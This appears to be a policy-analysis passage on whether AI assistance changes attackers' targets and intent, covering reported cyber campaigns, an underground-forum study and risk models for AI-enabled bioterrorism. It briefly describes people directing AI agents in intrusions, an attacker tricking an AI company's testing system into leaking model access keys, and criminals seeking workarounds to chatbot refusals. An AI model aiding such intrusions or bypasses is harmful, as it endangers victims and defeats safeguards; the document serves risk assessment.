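The table lists five campaigns in which attackers relied heavily on AI. *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, describes the attack on firewalls, the devices that control traffic into a network. Engadget's *Anthropic admits its AI is being used to conduct cybercrime* covers the earliest case, and the other three come from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

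| Campaign | Attacker | Aim | Targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion, reported in August 2025 | One criminal | Ransom | At least 17 organisations, some in healthcare, emergency services and government |
| Firewalls, January–February 2026 | One person or a small group | Probably money | More than 600 devices in over 55 countries |
| European politics, spring 2026 | One hacktivist | Political | 42 parties, media outlets, think tanks and suppliers; access to at least 14 |
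| Espionage, disrupted by August 2026 | A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | Intelligence | About 50 companies and government agencies |
| AI companies, disrupted by August 2026 | A Russian-speaking criminal | Money and access to an unreleased AI model | About 30 companies in four days |

The firewall case is the most informative about low-skilled attackers. AWS rates the attacker's ability as low to medium and thinks the campaign would previously have needed a much larger and more skilled team. The attacker got in through login pages that the firewalls' owners had left open to the internet with weak passwords, not through any flaw in the firewalls. The attacker scanned for such devices worldwide rather than choosing an industry or country. Some organisations owned several of the devices, so there were fewer victims than devices.

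AWS could see how the attacker dealt with harder targets because the attacker had left working notes on a publicly accessible server. The AI-written attack plans included expected success rates. But anything beyond the simplest methods mostly failed, often because the victim had kept its systems up to date, and the attacker lacked the skill to adapt. The notes on one victim described its most important systems as "well-protected". The attacker usually moved on to an easier target.

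AI therefore seems to have helped this attacker reach many more victims, but not better-defended ones. The attacker did get deep into several organisations, stealing all their stored login details and going after backup servers, as criminals often do before demanding a ransom. AWS does not describe any earlier crimes by the attacker, who may therefore have been unable to run such a campaign without AI.

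The hacktivist's motive is closer to a terrorist's. This French-speaking attacker went after organisations connected with European politics and stole donor lists, membership records and a mailbox of 15,000 messages. The attacker then combined the stolen data with tens of millions of records from other breaches and published a search service that let anyone look up, by name, people linked to the targeted movement. Anthropic attributes the whole platform to one person. AI evidently increased the harm this person could do to political opponents. It is less clear whether the attacker had always wanted to expose them on this scale, in which case AI unblocked an existing aim, or thought of it only once AI had made it practical.

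Some attackers found a way in before they had found a victim. Anthropic also disrupted suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. One of them downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and automatically searched them for passwords and access keys that developers had left inside. Keys from this search and a similar one gave that affiliate access to most of its confirmed victims. The World Trade Center attackers, by contrast, seem to have settled on the target and then looked for a method. The collective's victims included an airline with tens of millions of passenger records, but ShinyHunters was already known for very large thefts, so a large victim is not evidence that AI changed its ambitions.

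### A criminal who did change targets

The attacker who targeted AI companies had previously broken into hotel booking and financial technology platforms. In one intrusion, they stole about 26 gigabytes of data and sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it. The attacker later used similar methods to trick an AI company's automated testing system into revealing its access keys for several AI models, then tried much the same approach on about 30 other AI companies.

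This is substitution, and we know what the attacker targeted before and after, which we almost never know in the terrorism cases. But Anthropic's account suggests that the attacker chose the new targets because they had become more valuable, not because AI had made a difficult target reachable. Criminals can sell stolen keys or use them to run attacks that the victim pays for and that appear to come from the victim. In the earlier worked example, this would raise the value of the plan rather than its chance of success.

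The same attacker also persisted against a well-defended target. The stated goal was access to an unreleased version of Claude, and the attacker tried more than a dozen ways to get it, all of which failed. The firewall attacker could give up on one victim because another would be just as profitable, but this attacker had no easier victim to move on to because only Anthropic could supply an unreleased Claude model.

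### Cheaper attacks and smaller victims

Attackers who use AI may typically pick smaller targets. Anthropic argues that AI reduces the labour and skill an attack requires but leaves the potential payoff much the same, so "previously marginal targets" become worth attacking.

Suppose an attack on a small firm brings in $1,000 on average and costs $3,000 in labor, while an attack on a large firm brings in $40,000 and costs $30,000. Only the large firm is worth attacking. If AI cuts both costs by 90%, attacking the large firm becomes more profitable, but attacking the small one now makes a $700 profit too, and there are many more small firms. The average victim would then be smaller even if criminals still attacked every large firm.

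For criminals to move up to better-defended victims, AI would have to improve their chances of getting in, as well as make attempts easier. It may be starting to improve those chances for more skilled people. The group that included two undergraduates used AI agents to look for unknown flaws in security products and network appliances. One search of network appliances found more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. The group's agents also searched for weaknesses at foreign ministries and other government bodies abroad, but Anthropic says its members limited their own hands-on work to victims in China.

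In nearly all these campaigns, people still chose the targets. Anthropic found that attackers delegated much of the searching, intrusion and theft to AI, sometimes for days at a time, but stayed heavily involved in deciding whom to attack and how to profit.

### What ordinary cybercriminals do with AI

Campaigns that companies choose to publish are a poor guide to ordinary crime. Anthropic calls its cases notable and novel rather than typical. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, point out that security companies have an incentive to present small experiments as a major trend. They instead studied what cybercriminals tell one another, collecting 97,895 AI-related discussion threads started between November 2022 and December 2025 from a large archive of underground forums. They used software to sort the threads by topic and read about 3,200 closely.

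The researchers found no discussion of new targets or markets, apart from speculation about news stories. Novices had little success writing hacking tools with AI and mostly kept to ready-made scripts. People who could already program found AI more useful, largely for routine coding. AI caught on mainly in schemes that were already highly automated and earned little from each attempt, such as spam websites, social media bots and some romance fraud.

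Hughes and colleagues think that most of these criminals were not held back by a lack of technical skill. They could already buy tools or rent services from other criminals, and their success depended more on organisation, marketing and getting the money out. If that is right, AI removed an obstacle that few of them faced, so they had no reason to choose different targets. Hegghammer similarly argues that jihadis have made limited use of AI because they have no operational need for it.

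Some fraudsters did reconsider how they chose victims, but they were responding to changes in the market. Romance scammers complained that lonely people were turning to chatbots and that others had become suspicious of automated messages. Some discussed giving more personal attention to fewer people and earning more from each.

Safeguards may also have limited what criminals tried. After late 2024, forum users complained that ways around a chatbot's refusals were hard to find and usually stopped working within a week. The forums are therefore weaker evidence of what criminals would do with a capable model that never refused.

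Hughes and colleagues extended the study to July 10, 2026. Criminals widely used Claude for general programming by then, but newcomers still complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of it without expertise. The study covers forums that anyone can join, so it misses closed groups and the most professional criminals. Anyone who found a profitable new kind of victim would also have good reason to keep quiet. Hughes and colleagues accept this, but argue that a major change would have produced a visible trade in new tools and services.

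### The rise in attacks since September 2026

The study ended before a sharp increase in AI-assisted attacks. On November 24, 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were combining widely available attack software, designed for testing defences, with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. This software works faster and searches more thoroughly than people, and it costs little to run. But the weaknesses it exploited were familiar, and the NCSC thought good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen.

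The NCSC had predicted much of this. In an earlier forecast, it expected that by 2027 AI would increase attacks on systems whose owners had not installed security fixes. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of its latest annual review, the NCSC considers AI unlikely to fundamentally change hostile actors' goals, but highly likely to make these actors faster and more efficient and to increase the scale of their operations.

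The November finding does not necessarily conflict with the forum study, because the number of attacks can rise steeply without any attacker adopting a new aim. Hughes and colleagues asked whether criminals had changed their methods, business models and targets, while the NCSC reported how many attacks it was seeing and how they worked.

However, the NCSC's statement that the weaknesses were not new does not establish whether the victims were new. Software that searches exhaustively will find unprotected systems at organisations that nobody had previously thought worth the effort of attacking, and it may also find a way into prominent ones. Attackers reportedly used one such program, Artex, to break into the European Commission in October.

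Attackers may start to choose more dangerous targets. According to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, the NCSC expects that by 2028 attackers will probably use AI to exploit known weaknesses in old technology across critical national infrastructure. Such attacks could endanger lives. But if hostile states already carry out most attacks on this infrastructure, AI may mainly help them launch more attacks on the same kinds of target.

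### What might carry over to violence

As of May 2026, investigators had not confidently attributed a destructive cyberattack to any terrorist organisation, and cases published since then do not appear to change that. The cases in Anthropic's September report involved criminals, suspected state-sponsored groups and a hacktivist, and the FBI has linked Artex to criminals and state-sponsored groups.

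This absence is some evidence that terrorists have little interest in such attacks, since AI has made hacking skills much easier to obtain and some Islamic State supporters have discussed using them. The evidence is limited because the sharp rise in AI-assisted attacks began only a few months ago and failed attempts may never become public. Terrorists who want visible deaths may also see little use in disabling a computer network, so a lack of interest in hacking would not show a lack of interest in other difficult weapons.

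AI can do more of the attacker's work in cybercrime than in other kinds of attack. An AI agent can search for a victim, break in and copy the data, whereas someone who wants a biological weapon still has to obtain and handle materials. If greater capability usually drew attackers towards harder targets, we would expect to see that first in cybercrime. Low-skilled attackers have mostly gone for more of the same easy victims, which is a reason to doubt that greater capability generally has this effect.

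The comparison is weaker for attackers who care which target they hit. A criminal who wants money can get it from many companies, so they lose little by avoiding those with strong defences. Someone who wants to kill a particular politician, or as many people as possible, may not accept an easier target. The criminal who wanted an unreleased AI model kept trying after repeated failures, and a violent attacker with an equally specific aim might too.

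Cyberattackers can also try a hard target without giving up the easy ones. The firewall attacker could fail at one organisation and try another the same day, so he or she lost almost nothing by trying an overoptimistic plan and soon learned its limits. Someone planning a bombing or a shooting usually has to settle on one plan, and may be dead or in prison if it fails. If a chatbot wrongly persuaded such a person that a harder attack would work, they would have fewer chances to discover the mistake through small failures.

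## How risk models and expert estimates treat intent

An uplift test shows how much better people do at a task with AI. To turn the result into a forecast of harm, a modeller also has to estimate how many people will attempt an attack, or assume that AI leaves the number unchanged. The usual method multiplies four terms:

*Expected harm per year = number of potential attackers × share who attempt a given attack × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success*

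Uplift tests measure only the third term. Intent mostly affects the other three, because it determines who is planning violence, which attack they choose and how many deaths they aim for.

The five effects of AI help therefore change different factors in the product. Better execution raises the chance of success, and entry adds potential attackers. Unblocking and substitution both raise the share who attempt a hard attack, but substitution also reduces attacks of another kind. Escalation can increase the harm per successful attack or lead people to choose a deadlier attack.

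### The gap between ability and motive

Many warnings about AI and biological weapons rely on the idea that the people able to cause mass death are rarely the people who want to. In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024), Holden Karnofsky argues that few people have the expertise to make a given chemical or biological weapon, and even fewer have both the expertise and the desire to use it. He argues that an AI as good as a human expert would advise any determined user, so many more people could use such a weapon.

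Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggests in his 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that ability and motive may be negatively correlated. Someone able to release a plague probably has a PhD, a promising career and a lot to lose, and so is unlikely to want to kill strangers. If AI could guide an unskilled person through the whole process, a "disturbed loner" would have a virologist's ability without the same reasons for restraint.

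Suppose that in a population of a million, 100 people have the skill to make a certain weapon and 100 would use it if they could. If skill and motive are unrelated, the expected number of people with both is only 0.01, and it is lower if skilled people are less violent than average. An AI that gave everyone the skill would raise the number to 100. Real AI would enable far fewer people, because they would still need materials, money and patience. Karnofsky notes that restrictions on DNA synthesis, for example, might make some weapons infeasible even with expert advice.

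In this argument, the additional attackers already wanted to kill many people and only a lack of skill stopped them, so AI doesn't have to change anyone's aims. The argument also fits the way companies test their models. In the ideal experiment Karnofsky describes, researchers would tell novices to make a weapon and measure how many succeeded.

Amodei points out that if an attack requires great skill, the people who succeed will be skilled even if skilled people are generally less violent. Bergen's study, in which more than half of the jihadists had attended university, therefore doesn't necessarily contradict him. He predicts that many less capable people would attempt such attacks if AI removed the need for skill, as already happens with crimes such as school shootings.

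The comparison with shootings also gives a rough idea of how many people act on such a motive when the means are easy to get. The 165 public shootings in Lankford and Silver's data, each with at least four deaths in the United States, average about three a year. Three attackers a year is a tiny share of the people who could get a gun, but it would be far too many if each had a weapon that could kill millions.

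### How many people have such aims

AI can help only people who already want to carry out a harder attack, and there may be very few of them. CSIS argues that most terrorist organisations have shown little interest in mass-casualty biological attacks. Even very violent groups usually want a political or symbolic effect, and they have supporters an epidemic could kill. CSIS is more worried about cults and nihilistic individuals who want mass death for its own sake and have no supporters to lose. The FBI now has a category for "nihilistic violent extremists", but that does not show how many there are.

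The START data on CBRN pursuit give a rough lower figure of about 18 cases a year worldwide (517 between 1990 and 2017). Not everyone involved wanted mass casualties, and the data can't show how many other people did but never acted on it.

Amodei thinks the best objection to his argument is a related one, that people who could use AI to make a biological weapon might not want to. The weapon could infect them, it doesn't suit fantasies of military-style violence, and it is hard to aim at particular people. The work might also take months, and disturbed people may mostly lack the patience for it.

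He still thinks it would be reckless to rely on this. Motives can change, some terrorists are very patient, and one successful attack would be enough, however rare the motive. He also describes styles of mass murder as a kind of fad. In the United States, serial killing was common in the 1970s and 1980s and mass shootings increased later, without any new technology to explain the change. Attackers' past lack of interest in biological weapons may be a poor guide to the future. But the same history suggests that killers copy one another more than they respond to what is feasible. If so, making a weapon easier to obtain might have little effect until somebody had used it in a widely publicised attack.

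### An example with 1,000 attackers

The risk depends heavily on whether the number of attempts changes. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 people plan violence in a given year, 1% of them try a hard weapon, and 1% of those attempts succeed.

| Situation | Attempts | Chance of success | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 10 | 1% | 0.1 |
| AI triples the chance of success | 10 | 3% | 0.3 |
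| The share who try also rises to 4% | 40 | 3% | 1.2 |
| The share rises to 4%, but newcomers do no better than people without AI | 40 | 3% for 10 people, 1% for 30 | 0.6 |

A model with a fixed number of attempts would give 0.3 in all three situations with AI. In the last situation, the newcomers account for half of the expected successes even though AI has not improved their chances of success. They might have switched because a chatbot made the weapon look easier than it was.

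If only 15 of the 1,000 people want the hard weapon, unblocking can raise the number of attempts to at most 15. With a 3% chance of success each, 15 attempts give 0.45 expected successes a year. Reaching 40 attempts would require people to choose a weapon they had not previously wanted, or new people to become attackers.

The extra attempts may also replace other violence. Suppose the 30 newcomers gave up conventional attacks that each had a 60% chance of success and would have killed two people if successful. That would mean 18 fewer successful conventional attacks and 36 fewer deaths. If the newcomers' hard attacks each had a 1% chance of success, the successful ones would have to kill more than 120 people on average to outweigh this reduction. An engineered epidemic could easily kill that many, but the crude chemical attacks that dominate the CBRN records would not. If the newcomers would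 otherwise have done nothing, there would be no conventional attacks to replace.

### Biological risk estimates

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report from the research organisation GovAI, applies a longer version of the product to individuals or very small groups who engineer a virus to cause an epidemic. It multiplies six terms: the number of people with the relevant education and money, the share who could make the virus in a laboratory, the share who could overcome practical obstacles such as screening and police attention, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic, and the resulting deaths.

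In Righetti's main AI scenario, AI enables an extra 10% of people with a STEM degree to make an influenza virus, and helps them write a satisfactory attack plan. The yearly chance of an epidemic caused by such an attacker rises from 0.15% to about 1%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The uncertainty is very large, and the 90% range for the yearly chance with AI runs from 0.15% to 13%.

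Most of the model's terms concern what people can do, but Righetti also gives the rate at which people in each group try to make a virus, where trying means roughly a month or more of effort. The last column below multiplies each group's rate by its size.

| Group | People worldwide | Attempts per million people a year, without AI | With AI | Implied attempts a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory biology PhDs | 150,000 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.05 in both cases |
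| STEM graduates | 20 million | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.6, rising to 1.2 |
| Others | 200 million | 0.01 | 0.02 | 2, rising to 4 |

These rates imply two to three serious attempts a year without AI and about five with it. Every biological attack in START's database since 2011 has used a toxin, not an infectious agent. So if Righetti's baseline is right, nearly all the people making these attempts must give up, fail or get caught before they attack.

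Righetti's overview of the model lists no direct effect of AI on the attempt rate, though it suggests that AI might make bioterrorism more salient. The estimates still double the rate for the two less skilled groups. By a rough calculation from the central figures, the yearly chance of an epidemic with AI would be about 0.6% without this doubling, instead of 1%. About half of the estimated increase in risk therefore comes from more people trying, and the rest from people being more capable.

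The doubling could reflect unblocking, substitution or entry, and only unblocking would be limited by how many people already have the ambition.

The baseline rates also raise a problem for the idea that ability and motive rarely overlap. Amodei thinks the most skilled people are probably less likely to want mass death, yet Righetti puts biology PhDs' attempt rate at ten times that of STEM graduates. Both could be right if skilled people try more often because they expect to succeed. In that case, giving other people the same skill might lead them to try much more than twice as often. If all three groups tried as often as the PhDs, there would be about 66 attempts a year. This is an extreme case, but the attempt rate is one of the terms for which Righetti rates the available evidence as low.

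Righetti pays more attention to how long people keep trying. Righetti estimates that about 32% of those who put in a month of work would continue for three months and 8% for a year. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 subject experts and 22 "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting events. According to Righetti, their median estimates were about 35% for three months and 5% for a year. As a check, Righetti looked at how long people keep up diets, New Year's resolutions and gym memberships.

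Attackers might give up on making a virus because they have easier options, such as conventional explosives. The model therefore includes the choice between weapons, but only after someone has started work on a virus. The estimates of persistence assume that the person already intends bioterrorism, so they can't show how many people would form that intention because of AI. They also don't show whether AI would keep people working on the virus by speeding up progress or draw them away by making a bomb easier to build.

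Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed Righetti's analysis gave slightly lower figures. Their median estimate of the annual chance of an epidemic rose from 0.1% to 0.6%, and expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000. Their rough agreement with Righetti is somewhat reassuring, but they were responding to Righetti's model and may have stayed close to its numbers.

### Letting attackers' behaviour change

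The December 2025 paper *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, led by researchers at SaferAI, models AI's possible effects on the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, their chance of success and the damage. The researchers estimate volume uplift (the proportional change in total attempts), target uplift (a move to larger or better-defended victims) and efficacy uplift (the chance of success with AI divided by the chance without it).

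For example, if AI increased the number of attackers from 100 to 150 and each attacker's yearly attempts from 10 to 20, volume uplift would be 3. The researchers looked for target uplift by comparing attacks on small and large companies, and on small and large infrastructure.

Nine cybersecurity experts estimated the terms for one of the nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on small companies. They gave their estimates separately, discussed them in a workshop and then revised them. The researchers used an AI model to play five different experts to cover all nine scenarios. Both the human and simulated experts judged how attackers would behave if AI could complete particular hacking exercises.

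In seven of the nine scenarios, estimated total harm was higher with the best AI available at the time than without AI. Volume uplift was largest for phishing by amateurs and for data theft. None of the four terms consistently accounted for most of the increase, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. The simulated experts thought more frequent attacks would increase the risk of arrest and strain attackers' infrastructure.

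The results show no clear target uplift for ransomware. The estimated number of attackers pursuing small companies rose, but the number pursuing large ones barely changed. This fits the case of the firewall attacker, who used AI to reach many more victims but usually gave up on well-defended ones. For infrastructure, the estimated number of attackers pursuing large facilities rose relative to the number pursuing small ones, especially with an AI that could complete every exercise. However, successful attacks on large facilities increased less than those on small ones. AI might therefore encourage attackers to choose harder targets before it makes them much better at attacking them.

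These results depend heavily on the simulated experts, because human experts estimated only the small-company scenario. In that scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities of success were on average within 6% of the human estimates, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The human experts disagreed with one another much more about quantities than about probabilities. The least certain estimates were therefore often those about attackers' behaviour. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions.

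Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, model harm from catastrophic terrorism as the attempt rate times the success rate times severity. They judge how likely each factor is to increase, without giving exact numbers. They consider it a "realistic possibility" that AI help with planning will raise both the attempt rate and the success rate in the near term, and "likely or probable" as AI agents become more capable. They think severity is less likely to increase because attackers would still have to obtain materials and carry out the attack. These judgements cover the direction of each change but not its size, so a "likely" increase in attempts could still be small.

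By contrast, they expect the skills that fighters learn in war zones to make attacks more successful but not more frequent, because training improves execution without changing motivation. AI planning help doesn't necessarily change motivation either, but they expect it to raise the attempt rate by allowing untrained people to try. The difference makes sense if war-zone training mostly reaches people who would fight anyway, while chatbots reach people who would otherwise have given up. In that case, AI increases attempts mainly by removing an obstacle for people who already wanted to attack.

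Kempkey and colleagues also treat a lack of desire as a barrier to catastrophic attacks, but their attempt rate does not distinguish a group that overcomes this reluctance from one that only gains a missing skill.

Models that rely on past attempts may miss a change in attackers' choices. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) warn about the "Lucretius problem", the tendency to infer future risks only from past experience. They ask whether the teams in RAND's early trial of biological attack planning would later have chosen a deadlier weapon, which the trial couldn't show.

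One proposal is for one group to write detailed disaster scenarios while insurance underwriters separately estimate the probability and cost of each. US insurers already estimate their losses from a hypothetical terrorist attack with radioactive material, but the scenario specifies the weapon, place and time. To study attackers' choices, scenario writers would also need to describe the options an attacker had considered, and underwriters would need to estimate how likely the attacker would be to choose each one with and without AI.

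### Why experts disagree

CSIS expects AI to make less skilled attackers modestly more competent but does not expect a dramatic rise in sophisticated attacks, partly because groups that try something new risk failure and exposure. Amodei sees a serious risk of a major biological attack within a few years that could cause millions of casualties.

CSIS and Amodei differ largely because CSIS mainly describes typical terrorists, while Amodei worries about rare exceptions. Thousands of attackers could keep using guns and bombs, as CSIS expects, even if one person carried out the attack Amodei fears. CSIS also thinks the small chance of a catastrophe justifies continued vigilance. They disagree more about how many exceptional attackers there are and how much AI could help them than about what most terrorists will do.

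Experts who use similar models can still reach very different conclusions, as Righetti shows with two earlier estimates of the risk of nuclear terrorism. The disagreement about AI may persist for the same reason, since the models depend on judgements about people who have not yet attacked.

CSIS's view would be harder to defend if established groups with supporters to protect began serious work on biological weapons after getting help from AI. Evidence that untrained people were getting well beyond planning would also count against it. A single attempt by a cult would be weaker evidence against it, because CSIS already considers cults an exception.

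The more alarmed experts should become less worried if capable models were widely available without effective safeguards for years and few people tried to use them for such weapons. If safeguards were working, a lack of attempts would be weaker evidence about what people wanted. One or two years without an attack would be only weak evidence against Amodei's view, because he expects a delay between biological attacks becoming possible and someone carrying one out.

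Successful attacks are probably too rare to settle the disagreement. If the yearly chance of an epidemic were 1%, as in Righetti's AI scenario, the chance of having none in ten years would be about 90%. At the baseline rate of 0.15% a year, that chance would be about 98.5%, so ten years without an epidemic would be little help in telling which rate is right.

Attempts would be more informative if the authorities could find them. Righetti's figures imply about 13 attempts in five years without AI and 26 with it. If the authorities discovered one in ten, they would expect to find about one without AI and three with it, too small a difference to show whether AI had changed how many people try.
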